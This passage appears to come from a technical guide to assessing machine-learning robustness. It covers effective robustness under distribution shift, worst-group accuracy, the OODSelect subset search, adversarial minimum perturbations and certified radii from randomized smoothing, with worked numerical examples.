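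The choice is harder when each model scores higher on one of the tests. Suppose model A scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the shifted one, while model C scores 90% and 60%. If 20% of cases are shifted, C is still more accurate overall, by 84% to 79%. The models tie when the shifted share equals C's lead on the standard test divided by the extra points it loses under shift, which is 10 ÷ (30 − 5), or 40%. Above that share, A is more accurate. None of the robustness metrics measures the share of shifted cases in deployment, so the assessor has to estimate it from the place where the system will run. The calculation also assumes that shifted cases in use resemble those in the test and that all errors do equal harm.

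Effective robustness is more useful to a developer who wants to know whether a training technique improves robustness beyond what higher accuracy alone would predict. An assessor who has no shifted data for testing a new model of the ordinary kind can also use the baseline to estimate the model's likely accuracy under shift. How far to trust that estimate depends on how closely earlier models followed the baseline.

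### Evidence from 204 ImageNet models

In 2020, Taori and colleagues tested 204 existing ImageNet models under 213 conditions. The models included 78 standard ones, 86 that used a technique to increase robustness, and 30 trained on much more data than ImageNet provides. The conditions included seven natural shifts and many artificial ones, such as blur, simulated weather and adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes computed to make a model err.

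Models' standard accuracy predicted their accuracy on most of the natural shifts well. r² is the share of the variation between models that the fitted line accounts for. It was 1.00 for ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure, and 0.95 for both ObjectNet and a set of video frames. It was 0.83 for a second set of video frames, whose categories match ImageNet's poorly. Researchers disagree about how far this relationship extends to other kinds of data.

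ImageNet-A, one of the natural shifts, shows how the choice of test images can break the linear pattern. It contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 did barely better than chance on it, while among more accurate models, each extra percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet came with at least eight extra points on ImageNet-A. Extending a line fitted to the weaker models would have badly underestimated the accuracy of the stronger ones.

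Robustness to artificial shifts was at most a weak guide to robustness on natural ones. Among non-standard models, effective robustness to image corruptions had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2 and −0.01 on ObjectNet. For the two sets of video frames, the correlations were 0.61 and 0.52. Robustness to adversarial attacks was a weaker guide, with correlations between −0.26 and 0.36 on the same four shifts. One model trained on images with altered colour saturation lost 1 point when the researchers changed the saturation, while a comparable ordinary model lost 12. But the same two models lost 18 and 19 points on a test of whether accuracy holds up between neighbouring video frames.

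Gu and colleagues reported correlations near 0.95 between accuracy under colour changes and robustness on video. Taori and colleagues later found correlations of roughly 0.1 to 0.5 after accounting for standard accuracy. They think standard accuracy explains much of the disagreement, since a more accurate model tends to do better on both tests, although differences in how the two teams prepared their videos may also have contributed.

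Models trained to resist adversarial attacks had effective robustness to the small changes between video frames. For versions of ResNet-50, it averaged +4.3 points on one of the video sets. But their relative robustness there averaged −8.5 points, which means that a ResNet-50 without this training was right more often on the same frames. Like model A, these models had a smaller drop than expected but a lower score.

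Training on larger and more diverse data was the only approach that improved robustness to several natural shifts, and it didn't always work. Models trained on a billion Instagram images had an effective robustness of about 1.5 points on ImageNetV2, while a model trained on 300 million images from Google had −0.23. Quantity alone didn't seem to matter, since models trained on as little as one thirty-second of ImageNet were less accurate but had the same effective robustness. These experiments covered only datasets smaller than ImageNet, so size might still matter for larger ones.

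### What image-text models changed

The largest departure from the old baseline came a year later with CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with their captions, using 400 million pairs from the internet. A user can turn CLIP into a classifier by supplying the category names, without training it on labelled examples. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) found in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* that CLIP models used this way reduced the gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on seven natural shifts by up to 75%.

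Adapting CLIP to ImageNet by fitting a simple classifier on top of it raised ImageNet accuracy by 9.2 points, to 85.4%, but slightly lowered average accuracy on the natural shifts. Accuracy rose on ImageNetV2, the set most like ImageNet, but fell by 3.8 points on ObjectNet and 4.7 on ImageNet-R, which consists of paintings, sculptures and other renditions. An assessor relying on the baseline for ordinary models would have expected a clear improvement on all of the shifted datasets.

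CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways, so Fang, Ilharco and colleagues tested the possible causes of its robustness separately in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022). They recovered the original captions of 463,622 ImageNet photographs and trained some models on the captions and others on the usual labels. Both followed roughly the same line, far below CLIP, so learning from language was not the cause. A classifier trained without any language model on a collection of 15 million web images also had about the same effective robustness as a CLIP model trained on that collection. Rewording the category descriptions given to CLIP raised effective robustness only by lowering accuracy, as random guessing does. Fang and colleagues conclude that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from the range of images in its training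 data.

Part of the apparent gain also comes from the choice of standard test. ImageNet is not a sample of the data CLIP learned from, so CLIP's accuracy on it isn't a standard accuracy in the strict sense. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on the web images Fang and colleagues had used. With ImageNet as the standard test, the web-trained models generally looked more robust on ImageNetV2. With a test drawn from the web images, the ImageNet models mostly looked more robust. Shi and colleagues remove the contradiction by fitting the baseline on both standard accuracies, x and y:

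logit(shifted) = w₁ × logit(x) + w₂ × logit(y) + b

On this baseline, the average effective robustness of models trained on LAION, another collection of captioned web images, fell from 6.0 points to zero. The average error in predicting accuracy on ImageNet-R fell from 9.2 points to 1.3. For downloaded CLIP models that played no part in the fit, effective robustness on ImageNet-R fell from 39.8 points to 7.5, leaving some of it unexplained. The models' accuracy on shifted data is the same under either baseline, but the explanation for it changes from a special ability to cope with shifts to good performance on data closer to what the models have already seen. An assessor needs to know a model's training data to use the new baseline, so it can't be applied to models whose developers keep that data private.

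If that explanation is right, CLIP should do badly on images unlike its training data. Almost nothing in that data resembled the handwritten digits in a classic test set, and Radford and colleagues found that CLIP read only 88% of them correctly, fewer than a very simple model working directly from the pixels. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) similarly finds that CLIP is generally no more robust than comparable standard models, except on natural shifts.

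### Results from 2026

Recent tests again show that robustness to artificial changes doesn't carry over to natural ones. In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026) evaluated 22 vision-language models, including six versions of CLIP given extra training to resist adversarial attacks. These versions scored 34.2% on ImageNet-A, lower than standard CLIP. They also did worse on photographs of objects with a misleading word attached, such as a cat labelled "dog". SigLIP2, a newer image-text model, did best overall. The paper compares plain accuracy rather than effective robustness, so lower standard accuracy may partly explain the adversarially trained models' lower scores.

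Saxena and colleagues tested 11 openly available models from four families on 133 settings of artificial change. How damaged an image looks to a person was a poor guide to how much the change hurt the models' performance. Severe darkening lowered the MMBench scores of nine of the models by an average of 1.6 points, while a mild blur like that of frosted glass lowered them by 8.1. Turning the image upside down did more harm than 39 of the 42 severe corruptions. An assessor therefore can't assume that a change is safe just because it is hard to see.

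Most mild changes barely affected performance, but a few reduced it sharply. Molmo2-8B lost an average of about 2 points over the 133 settings but 33.9 points in the worst one. Across the models, the largest losses came from geometric distortion and from resampling, such as enlarging an image. If a product resizes every photograph before passing it to the model, the assessor should test that step separately, because its effect would barely show in the average.

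## Finding groups of cases that the average hides

Suppose the online shop updates its refund agent. Nine tenths of its customers write in English and the rest in Spanish. The old version decided 95% of the English requests and 55% of the Spanish ones correctly. The new version decides 97% and 45% correctly. Overall accuracy is:

- before the update: 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 55% = 91.0%
- after the update: 0.9 × 97% + 0.1 × 45% = 91.8%

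With 10,000 requests a month, the updated agent makes 80 fewer errors in total, but errors for Spanish-speaking customers rise from 450 to 550. A manager who sees only the average will approve the update. The average is also a poor forecast if the mix of customers changes. Once more than one request in six is in Spanish, the new version is less accurate overall than the old one.

### Worst-group accuracy

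Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among defined groups of test cases. For the refund agent, it falls from 55% to 45%, showing harm that the average hides.

Researchers often define the groups by combining the label with a feature that might mislead the model. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) gives the example of CelebA, a set of face photographs in which the task is to tell whether a person has blond hair. Very few of the photographs show blond men, so models typically learn to treat being a man as a sign that the person isn't blond. This is a spurious correlation, a pattern that helps prediction in the training data but does not hold in other settings. Combining hair colour with gender gives four groups, and the shortcut produces wrong answers for blond men.

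To compute worst-group accuracy, somebody has to record the gender of the person in every test photograph. If nobody suspects that gender matters, blond men won't be counted as a separate group, and worst-group accuracy may look fine.

The metric is also noisy, because the worst group is often small. Taking the lowest of several scores makes this worse, since it tends to pick a group that scored low by chance. Suppose a system is right 90% of the time in each of ten groups, and the assessor tests 50 cases from each. The lowest of the ten scores will be about 83% on average, by chance alone.

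Small groups are a problem for training as well, so models often do worst on the groups where their accuracy is hardest to measure. *Where Detectors Fail* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a fake-news dataset with 2,615 items about society but only 236 about science. Two existing detectors did well on the large subjects and much worse on small ones such as science and the military. If a developer set aside a fifth of the science items for testing, a measured accuracy of 80% on those 47 items would have a margin of error of about 11 points either way.

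### Evidence that shifted accuracy follows standard accuracy

Assessors would have less need to examine groups separately if models that did better on the standard test also did better everywhere else. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) present the main evidence for this in *Accuracy on the Line*. They trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's accuracy on shifted data against its accuracy on the standard test, rescaling both with the probit function, which has much the same effect as the logit. For many shifts, the models lay close to a straight line, the kind of line used as the baseline for effective robustness.

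The fit was extremely close for a re-collected version of CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled photographs (r² = 0.995, from 1,060 models), and nearly as close for satellite images taken several years after the training images (r² = 0.984, from 162 models). The researchers scored each satellite-image model by its accuracy in the region of the world where it did worst, so worst-group accuracy can follow the line too. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line. Old methods also followed the same line as neural networks, including nearest neighbours, which classifies an image by finding similar ones in the training data.

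Miller and colleagues also reported exceptions. On the tissue slides from Dutch hospitals, models with a standard accuracy of 95% scored from about 50%, the level of guessing, to 95% at a new hospital. The line also fitted poorly for a version of a wildlife dataset that divided the training and test photographs differently. Adding ordinary random noise to the CIFAR-10 photographs gave an r² of only 0.44, but adding noise with the same statistical structure as the photographs gave 0.93.

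Their theoretical model helps to explain both the line and the exceptions. It has two classes of input, each forming a round cloud of points. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by α and their spread by γ, and also moves their centres in a random direction. For a simple linear classifier, Miller and colleagues prove that, when the inputs have many dimensions:

probit(shifted accuracy) ≈ (α ÷ γ) × probit(standard accuracy)

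If α ÷ γ is 0.7, a model with 90% standard accuracy should score about 82% after the shift, and one with 95% should score about 88%. The proof assumes that the direction of the shift is unrelated to what the model has learned. Miller and colleagues note that the line can disappear if an adversary who knows the models chooses the direction. A shift that reverses a shortcut breaks this assumption even without an adversary, because it changes the pattern that the models rely on.

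### Evidence that the relation can reverse

On the tissue slides, higher standard accuracy can go with lower shifted accuracy. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, started with ten neural networks that differed only in their random seed. ("ID" means in-distribution, or standard, and "OOD" means out-of-distribution, or shifted.) They retrained only the last layer of each network, for one to ten passes through the data. For nearly every network, the retrained versions that did better on slides from the original hospitals tended to do worse on slides from the new hospital.

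The differences in standard accuracy were small, so Teney and colleagues also trained sets of 24 last layers with a penalty for relying on the same features. These covered a wider range of accuracies and made the pattern clearer. Shifted accuracy first rose with standard accuracy and then fell. They also found some degree of reversal in four of five other datasets, using common training methods without the penalty.

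Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed these cases because of how they chose their models. When Teney and colleagues kept only the models trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, the downward trend vanished and the remaining pattern looked like underspecification. A study that keeps only the models with the best standard accuracy also misses these cases, because it discards models with lower standard accuracy but better shifted accuracy. Teney and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how common such trade-offs are.

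*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that wrong labels in the training data can also be enough to reverse the relation when the inputs contain nuisance features, meaning details irrelevant to the task. To reproduce a wrong label, a model has to use something other than the real signal. It can use the irrelevant details, but this stops working when they change in new data. Training on more data of the same kind doesn't solve the problem and may make it worse.

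### How OODSelect searches for a reversal

Even where the overall relation is positive, it may be negative for a large part of the data. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, introduce OODSelect, a method for finding such a part without any group labels. It works as follows:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of different models on the original data and measure their standard accuracy.
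2. Run every model on every shifted case and record a 1 for each right answer and a 0 for each wrong one.
3. Choose a subset size, S, and give every shifted case a weight between 0 and 1. A model's accuracy on the subset is the weighted average of its 1s and 0s.
4. Adjust the weights in small steps to make this quantity as low as possible: correlation between standard accuracy and subset accuracy + λ × (S − sum of the weights)². The second term keeps the subset close to the chosen size, and λ sets how strictly.
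5. Measure the correlation again using models that played no part in choosing the subset.

Salaudeen and colleagues used 60% of the models to select the cases, 20% to choose between versions of the subset, and the last 20% to get the final result. They compared each subset with two others of the same size, one drawn at random and one with the cases that models got wrong most often.

For the chest X-rays, they trained 1,800 models on four collections to tell whether an image shows any abnormality, then tested them on 71,433 images from a fifth. For wildlife, they trained 2,980 models to identify animals in photographs from three automatic cameras, then tested them on 6,122 from a fourth. The table gives correlations between standard accuracy and accuracy on the subset. Rank correlation uses only the order of the models, so a few extreme models can't dominate it.

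| Subset | Selected | Selected, by rank | Random | Most misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays: 10,000 (14%) | −0.99 | −0.99 | 0.84 | −0.37 |
| X-rays: 50,000 (70%) | −0.83 | −0.87 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| X-rays: 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| X-rays: all 71,433 | 0.85 | 0.84 | | |
| Wildlife: 1,000 (16%) | −0.77 | −0.22 | 0.89 | −0.24 |
| Wildlife: 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 | 0.90 | −0.22 |
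| Wildlife: 2,500 (41%) | −0.02 | 0.00 | 0.89 | 0.04 |
| Wildlife: all 6,122 | 0.89 | 0.60 | | |

Models with better standard accuracy tended to do worse on 50,000 of the X-rays, but they gained enough on the other 21,433 to make the correlation over the whole collection strongly positive. The wildlife result is weaker, and at 1,000 photographs the two kinds of correlation differ so much that a few unusual models may account for most of the effect. The selected wildlife photographs tended to show partly hidden animals or to come from the infrared camera, while those left out looked more like the training photographs, with the animal in the centre in daylight.

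### How much a selected subset proves

Someone who can choose freely among 71,433 images could find a subset with almost any property, but Salaudeen and colleagues argue that a subset chosen by luck would not produce the same reversal in new models. The reversal also persisted, though more weakly, when the models used to select the subset differed in design from those used to test it. The search doesn't always succeed. On a dataset of sketches, the largest subset that reached their threshold of −0.3 contained only 250 of 3,929 images, and its rank correlation was positive.

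For the X-rays, this is good evidence that the reversal wasn't pure chance. But the final test used new models on the same images, so it doesn't show that the reversal would recur in new patients from the same hospital, which is what an assessor needs to know.

Wrong labels in the test data could also produce a reversal without any shortcut. Suppose an X-ray of a healthy patient is labelled "abnormal". A good model will usually classify it as healthy and be marked wrong, while a poor model will more often match the label by mistake. OODSelect would tend to select such images. Comparison with the subsets of most-misclassified cases should help to rule this out. Salaudeen and colleagues describe the correlations in those subsets as close to zero, but the correlation was −0.44 for the 7,500 most misclassified X-rays. It was exactly zero for the smallest subset, probably because no model got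 any of the images right, in which case the result isn't evidence either way. Mislabelled images are unlikely to make up most of a subset of 50,000, but they could explain part of the effect. Radiologists could check by relabelling a sample.

A large subset also doesn't mean that many patients are worse off. Suppose a stronger model is 20 points less accurate than a weaker one on 10,000 images and 2 points more accurate on another 40,000. It makes 2,000 more errors on the first set and 800 fewer on the second, so its accuracy on all 50,000 is 2.4 points lower, even though it does better on four fifths of them. A correlation shows how consistently accuracy falls from model to model, but not by how much.

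In *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Jarvis quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, as saying that the model that is best on average could be the worst for 6% to 75% of new data. These percentages are the sizes of the largest subsets with a correlation of −0.3 or lower. A correlation of that size doesn't imply that the best model on average is the worst on the subset, let alone for every patient in it.

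The evidence also varies between datasets. For online comments, where the task is to detect toxic language, a subset of 25,000 of the 52,823 comments had a correlation of −0.96 and a rank correlation of −0.73, which supports the claim. For one hospital in the tissue-slide data, a subset of 60,000 patches had a correlation of −0.62 but a rank correlation of +0.28. Salaudeen and colleagues say that using ranks doesn't change their conclusions, but for this hospital it changes the correlation from negative to positive. The most defensible conclusion is the milder one in the abstract of their conference version, that the overall positive correlation "can be" an artifact of combining different kinds of cases.

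### Benchmarks that leave out the harmful shift

Some test sets may contain few cases in which a shortcut does harm. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a well-known set of chest images in which many patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest tube, which doctors insert as treatment after the diagnosis. A model trained on these images learned to use the tube as a sign of the condition. It could then miss a collapsed lung in an untreated patient, for whom the diagnosis matters most.

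Suppose one model looks only at the lungs and is right 85% of the time at the hospital that supplied the training data. A second model also uses the tube and is right 93% of the time. If a new hospital also takes most of its images after treatment, the second model may again do better, perhaps 90% to 83%. Higher standard accuracy would then appear to bring higher shifted accuracy. But on images taken before treatment, the second model might score 60% and the first still 83%.

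Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that most leading benchmarks resemble the new hospital in this example. They call a benchmark misspecified if it is meant to test robustness to spurious correlations but doesn't include a shift that makes those correlations harmful. They derive the conditions under which a shift reveals that a model relies on a spurious feature, and prove that standard and shifted accuracy are no longer positively related when those conditions hold. According to an earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, one such condition is that the spurious correlation reverses in the new data or becomes weak enough relative to the noise.

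*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared ordinary training with methods designed to make models work on data from unfamiliar sources. Across seven collections of datasets, carefully done ordinary training did as well as the best of these methods. The special methods may not work, or, if Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues are right, the datasets may have contained too little of the problem that the methods were meant to solve.

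OODSelect found apparent reversals inside some of the same benchmarks, which complicates this account. The cases where the shortcut hurts accuracy may be present but outnumbered, so that relying on it still raises the overall score. In either case, a strong positive correlation on a benchmark is poor evidence that models trained on the data are free of shortcuts. The correlation may still predict performance well at a hospital whose patients and procedures resemble those in the benchmark. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues recommend testing robustness to shortcuts with data from events that disrupt the usual patterns, such as a pandemic.

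### Searching for failing groups

An assessor can begin with the groups that the system's specification suggests, such as hospital, scanner or language, and then divide the cases under each label by any suspected shortcut. For the collapsed-lung classifier, the most important group is patients who have the condition but no tube. The assessor should report each group's size and accuracy, because a low score from 20 cases may be due to chance.

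When the data include many recorded attributes, software can search combinations of them for groups with unusual results. Salaudeen and colleagues mention Slice Finder, SSD++ and DivExplorer. These tools can only form groups from attributes that have been recorded.

OODSelect doesn't need recorded attributes, but it needs many models. The correlation settled only after about 610 models for the tissue slides and 1,010 for one set of photographs. Most buyers can't train that many, but they can use the subsets Salaudeen and colleagues published. These subsets may not transfer to a different kind of model. When the researchers ran ready-made vision-language models on them, they found positive correlations, between 0.62 and 1.00, but warned against reading this as robustness because the models may have seen all of the data in training, or none of it.

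Picking the cases that look least like the training data takes less effort, but it didn't find the same failures. Subsets chosen this way often had positive correlations. A model that relies on tubes may misread a chest X-ray without one, even if the X-ray looks ordinary.

Someone then has to work out what the cases in a subset have in common. For the X-rays, the researchers compared patient records and found that the subset differed from the full collection in sex, race, support devices and some conditions of the lining of the lungs. When they asked AI models to describe the subsets of photographs, the answers were unreliable. One answer described a subset of everyday photographs as "x-ray or radiographic". Experts who look through the cases may do better, but some features that models use are invisible to people.

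An assessor checking an update can compare the old and new versions case by case. Suppose the shop runs both versions of its agent on the same 1,000 requests, of which 100 are in Spanish. The new version might correct 18 of the old version's errors, all on English requests, and make 10 new errors, all on Spanish requests. It gets eight more requests right overall, but anyone who reads the 10 new errors will notice that those requests are all in Spanish.

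The assessor should confirm a suspected group on new cases, since a search through many groups is likely to find one that looks bad by chance. About 400 new Spanish requests would give a margin of error of 5 percentage points. If the result holds up, the shop could use the new version for English and the old one for Spanish. Overall accuracy would then be 92.8%, higher than with either version alone, though staff should probably handle requests from a group with 55% accuracy.

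## Measuring the distance to the nearest failure

A tumour classifier may label two mammograms correctly but be much closer to an error on one than on the other. It might take a heavy blur to change its answer on the first, but only a faint change to a few pixels on the second. Accuracy counts both answers as right, even within groups of cases, so the assessor has to measure how far each case is from an error to see the difference.

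### Minimum perturbation and worst-case accuracy

The minimum perturbation is the smallest change to an input that makes the system err without changing the correct answer. That condition is easy to meet with faint changes to a photograph but harder with text, where deleting the word "not" from a refund request can reverse the correct decision.

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers, one for each of the three colours of each pixel, so a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers. Suppose each runs from 0 to 1, and an edit increases 100 of them by 0.1 each. The largest change to any one value is 0.1, and the changes add up to 10. The length of the edit, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, is 1. An edit that changes a single value by 1 has the same length, but its largest change is ten times as big and its total change is a tenth as big.

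Worst-case accuracy is the share of test cases that a system gets right and would still get right after any change up to a stated size. Suppose a classifier gets one of five images wrong, and the minimum perturbations of the other four are 0.2, 0.4, 0.9 and 1.5. Its standard accuracy is 80%, but its worst-case accuracy is 40% for changes up to size 0.5 and zero for changes up to size 2.

The result depends heavily on how the size of a change is measured. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten image classifiers from *RobustBench* (2020), a standard benchmark for worst-case accuracy. Their scores were on average 23.5 percentage points lower when based on the worst result under several measures than when the test limited only the largest change to any one value. Models trained to withstand one kind of change were usually weakest when the test limited the sum of the changes instead.

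### What searches and proofs establish

Suppose a search finds a change of size 0.4 that makes the classifier err. The nearest failure is then at most 0.4 away, since a better search might find a smaller change. A search can therefore give only an upper bound on the minimum perturbation, and it gives no bound if it finds nothing. A proof that no change smaller than 0.1 causes an error gives a lower bound. Together, the two results show that the distance is between 0.1 and 0.4.

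The same reasoning applies to a whole test set. If a proof covers 490 of 1,000 images, a search finds errors on 400 (including images the classifier got wrong from the start), and the other 110 are undecided, worst-case accuracy is between 49% and 60%.

Exact methods can settle every case, but they require an enormous amount of computation. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, reported that nobody had scaled exact methods beyond moderate-sized networks. Conservative methods handle larger networks but sometimes fail to certify an image that is safe.

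Most published scores come from searches, which can miss the nearest failure, so they tend to be too high. *RobustBench* shows that original papers often overestimated the robustness of their own models. For language models, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences, most of which had originally reported near-zero attack success. Attackers who adapted to the defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

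Testing an image classifier on images with random noise is an easy way to check claims about its worst-case accuracy. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues tested several published defences that other researchers had already shown to be ineffective, and none of them improved accuracy on noisy images either (*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, 2019). A claimed large gain in worst-case accuracy is therefore suspect if accuracy under noise does not improve.

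### Estimating the distance from random noise

The check works because errors under noise and the distance to the nearest error are closely related. If the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat near an image, the error rate under noise determines the distance exactly:

1. Add random noise to every value in the image, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation s. Let m be the share of noisy copies that the classifier gets wrong.
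2. Draw a straight line from the image to the nearest point on the boundary, and call its length d. This kind of noise has the same spread in every direction, so the part of it that lies along the line also follows a bell curve with standard deviation s.
3. A flat boundary is at right angles to the line, so only this part of the noise can carry the image across. The classifier errs when it exceeds d.
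4. The probability of that is m = Φ(−d ÷ s), where Φ(t) is the probability that a value from a standard bell curve is below t.
5. Solving for d gives d = −s × Φ⁻¹(m), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ.

For an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so the boundary is 2.33s away. The noise is much longer than that. Each of the 150,528 values changes by about s, so the noise has a typical length of s√150,528, or 388s.

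| Error rate in noise | Distance to the boundary | Typical length of noise ÷ distance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.28s | 303 |
| 1% | 2.33s | 167 |
| 0.1% | 3.09s | 126 |
| One in a million | 4.75s | 82 |

A classifier can be right on 99% of noisy copies of an image and have an error 167 times closer to the original than a typical noisy copy. Random noise spreads over 150,528 directions, and only a tiny part of it points towards the boundary. Someone who knows the direction to the boundary can put the whole change into it, so a much smaller change is enough to cause an error.

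Ford and colleagues conclude that nearby errors need no special explanation, because a model that makes some mistakes under noise would be expected to have them. The table also shows that these errors are hard to remove, since reducing the error rate from 1% to one in a million only doubles the distance to the nearest error.

### Where the flat-boundary assumption fails

Neural networks don't have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues checked how far off the formula is. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the model erred 1% of the time and searched for the nearest error. For several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers, most results were close to the flat-boundary prediction. The prediction was least accurate for a model trained to withstand worst-case changes, whose nearest known errors were farther away than predicted.

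The formula can be badly wrong for a single image. At s = 0.08, the classifier labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle". The formula gives a distance of 0.246 to the boundary with that label, fairly close to the 0.189 at which a search found a poodle error. But a search for any wrong label found "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024, about a tenth of the distance estimated from the poodle errors.

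A curved boundary can make the formula wrong in either direction. If the errors form a small pocket beside the image, noise will rarely land in it, and the formula will overestimate the distance. If the errors are far from the image but surround it, noise may often reach them, and the formula will underestimate the distance.

A model trained to withstand small worst-case changes to its input can do worse than an ordinary model under random noise. One such model, for handwritten digits, apparently withstood worst-case changes by learning to treat each pixel as simply black or white. Under random noise, it got 78.2% of digits right, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary model. An assessor who used worst-case scores to predict performance under noise would have ranked the two models in the wrong order.

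A related result holds for a boundary of any shape, but it applies to the noisy copies instead of the clean image. If the classifier gets a share m of the copies wrong, at least half of all copies lie within −s × Φ⁻¹(m) of an error. At an error rate of 1%, that distance is again 2.33s. No boundary with the same error rate can keep the noisy copies farther from an error than a flat one does.

### A certified radius

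Cohen and colleagues use noise to prove a lower bound. Their method, randomized smoothing, turns a classifier into a voting system. It makes many copies of the image, adds random noise with standard deviation s to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. Let p₁ be the probability of the most common answer on a noisy copy, and p₂ that of the runner-up. No change to the image shorter than R can alter the result of the vote, where:

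R = (s ÷ 2) × [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

R is the certified radius. If the runner-up gets all the remaining votes, p₂ is 1 − p₁ and the formula becomes R = s × Φ⁻¹(p₁), the same as the flat-boundary distance. The formula holds for a boundary of any shape. Changing the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies, and among all classifiers with the same p₁, the top class loses votes fastest in one whose boundary is flat and at right angles to the movement. Even there, the top class keeps its majority until the change reaches R, so it does in every other classifier too.

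Suppose s is 0.5 and the classifier labels 99,000 of 100,000 noisy copies "panda". The assessor can then be 99.9% confident that the true probability of that label is at least 98.9%. Φ⁻¹(0.989) is 2.29, so R is 0.5 × 2.29, or about 1.1. A change of that length could turn one colour value from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over a 224 by 224 image, it would alter each value by less than one of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file.

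More copies help only slowly. Even if all 100,000 agreed, the certified radius would be only about 1.9. Certifying one ImageNet photograph took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds. They certified 500 of them, with these results:

| Radius | Right and certified to that radius | Right without any change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

Larger radii need more noise, which makes the images harder to classify. The middle column is a lower bound on worst-case accuracy, so the other images don't necessarily have errors within the radius.

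The guarantee covers the voting system, not the original classifier, so a buyer who wants it has to run the vote for every prediction in deployment. With 100 copies per image, a prediction took 0.15 seconds, but the vote was too close to call for 12% of images. With 10,000 copies, that share fell to 1%. An attacker could also make close votes more common, because the proof rules out a change of winner but still allows the majority to shrink.

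### From one image to a whole dataset

A new hospital or a new group of customers changes the whole collection of cases. *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis* (Blanchet, Cui and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea of a smallest harmful change to whole datasets. Its method looks for the smallest change to a dataset that raises a model's average loss to a chosen level, where loss is a score for how bad an answer is. If a wrong answer scores 1 and a right one 0, the average loss is the error rate.

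The method can change the dataset by altering cases, as when a scanner adds blur, and by giving some cases more weight, as when one kind of patient becomes more common. Every case starts with a weight of 1, and the average weight must stay at 1. In one version, the cost of moving a case and giving it weight w is:

cost = θ₁ × w × (distance moved)² + θ₂ × (w × ln w − w + 1)

The labels stay fixed. θ₁ sets the penalty for altering cases and θ₂ sets the penalty for reweighting them, so a very high value of either rules out that kind of change. The model's stability is the lowest average penalty at which the average loss reaches the chosen level.

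Blanchet and colleagues illustrate this with 200 invented cases, 1% of which the model gets wrong, and a target error rate of 30%. If only reweighting is allowed, the smallest change that reaches the target gives each of the two wrong cases a weight of 30 and each of the other 198 about 0.71. If only alterations are allowed, at least 58 correctly classified cases have to cross the decision boundary, so the distance depends on how much each must be altered to cross it. If both are allowed, the solution combines more moderate amounts of each.

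The reweighting solution is of little use to an assessor. It depends only on the original error rate, so two models with the same accuracy get the same stability even if one fails only on Spanish requests. It also assumes that the mix of cases can shift towards only those the model gets wrong. In practice, an increase in the share of Spanish requests would also bring in requests the model handles correctly. The measure is more informative when it also allows the cases to be altered, or when the loss reflects how wrong and how confident each answer is.

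On records for predicting income, health insurance cover and deaths from COVID-19, models trained to withstand altered inputs were more stable when alterations added little to the measured distance. Models trained to do well on difficult cases were more stable when reweighting added little. These results suggest that the measure detects what it was designed to detect, but they don't show that it can forecast a model's losses in a particular state or year.

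Changing one feature at a time may be more useful. In the income data, Blanchet and colleagues found that two models were especially sensitive to whether the record identified a person as American Indian. One, a small neural network, was right 82% of the time overall but only 72% for the racial group where it did worst. The search pointed towards a group whose lower accuracy the average had hidden, but someone still had to compare accuracy between groups to confirm it.

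### The fragility constant

Stability gives the cost of reaching one level of loss. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, study a measure of how fast the loss can rise as the data move away from the original sample. The fragility constant, k, is the smallest number for which this holds for every possible dataset:

average loss on the new data − τ ≤ k × distance between the new data and the original data

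Here τ is the level of loss that the user accepts at the start. The distance between two datasets is how far cases have to move, on average, to turn one into the other, when the cases are matched to keep that average as small as possible. If τ is 2, k is 0.5 and the new data are 4 units away, the average loss can be at most 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 4.

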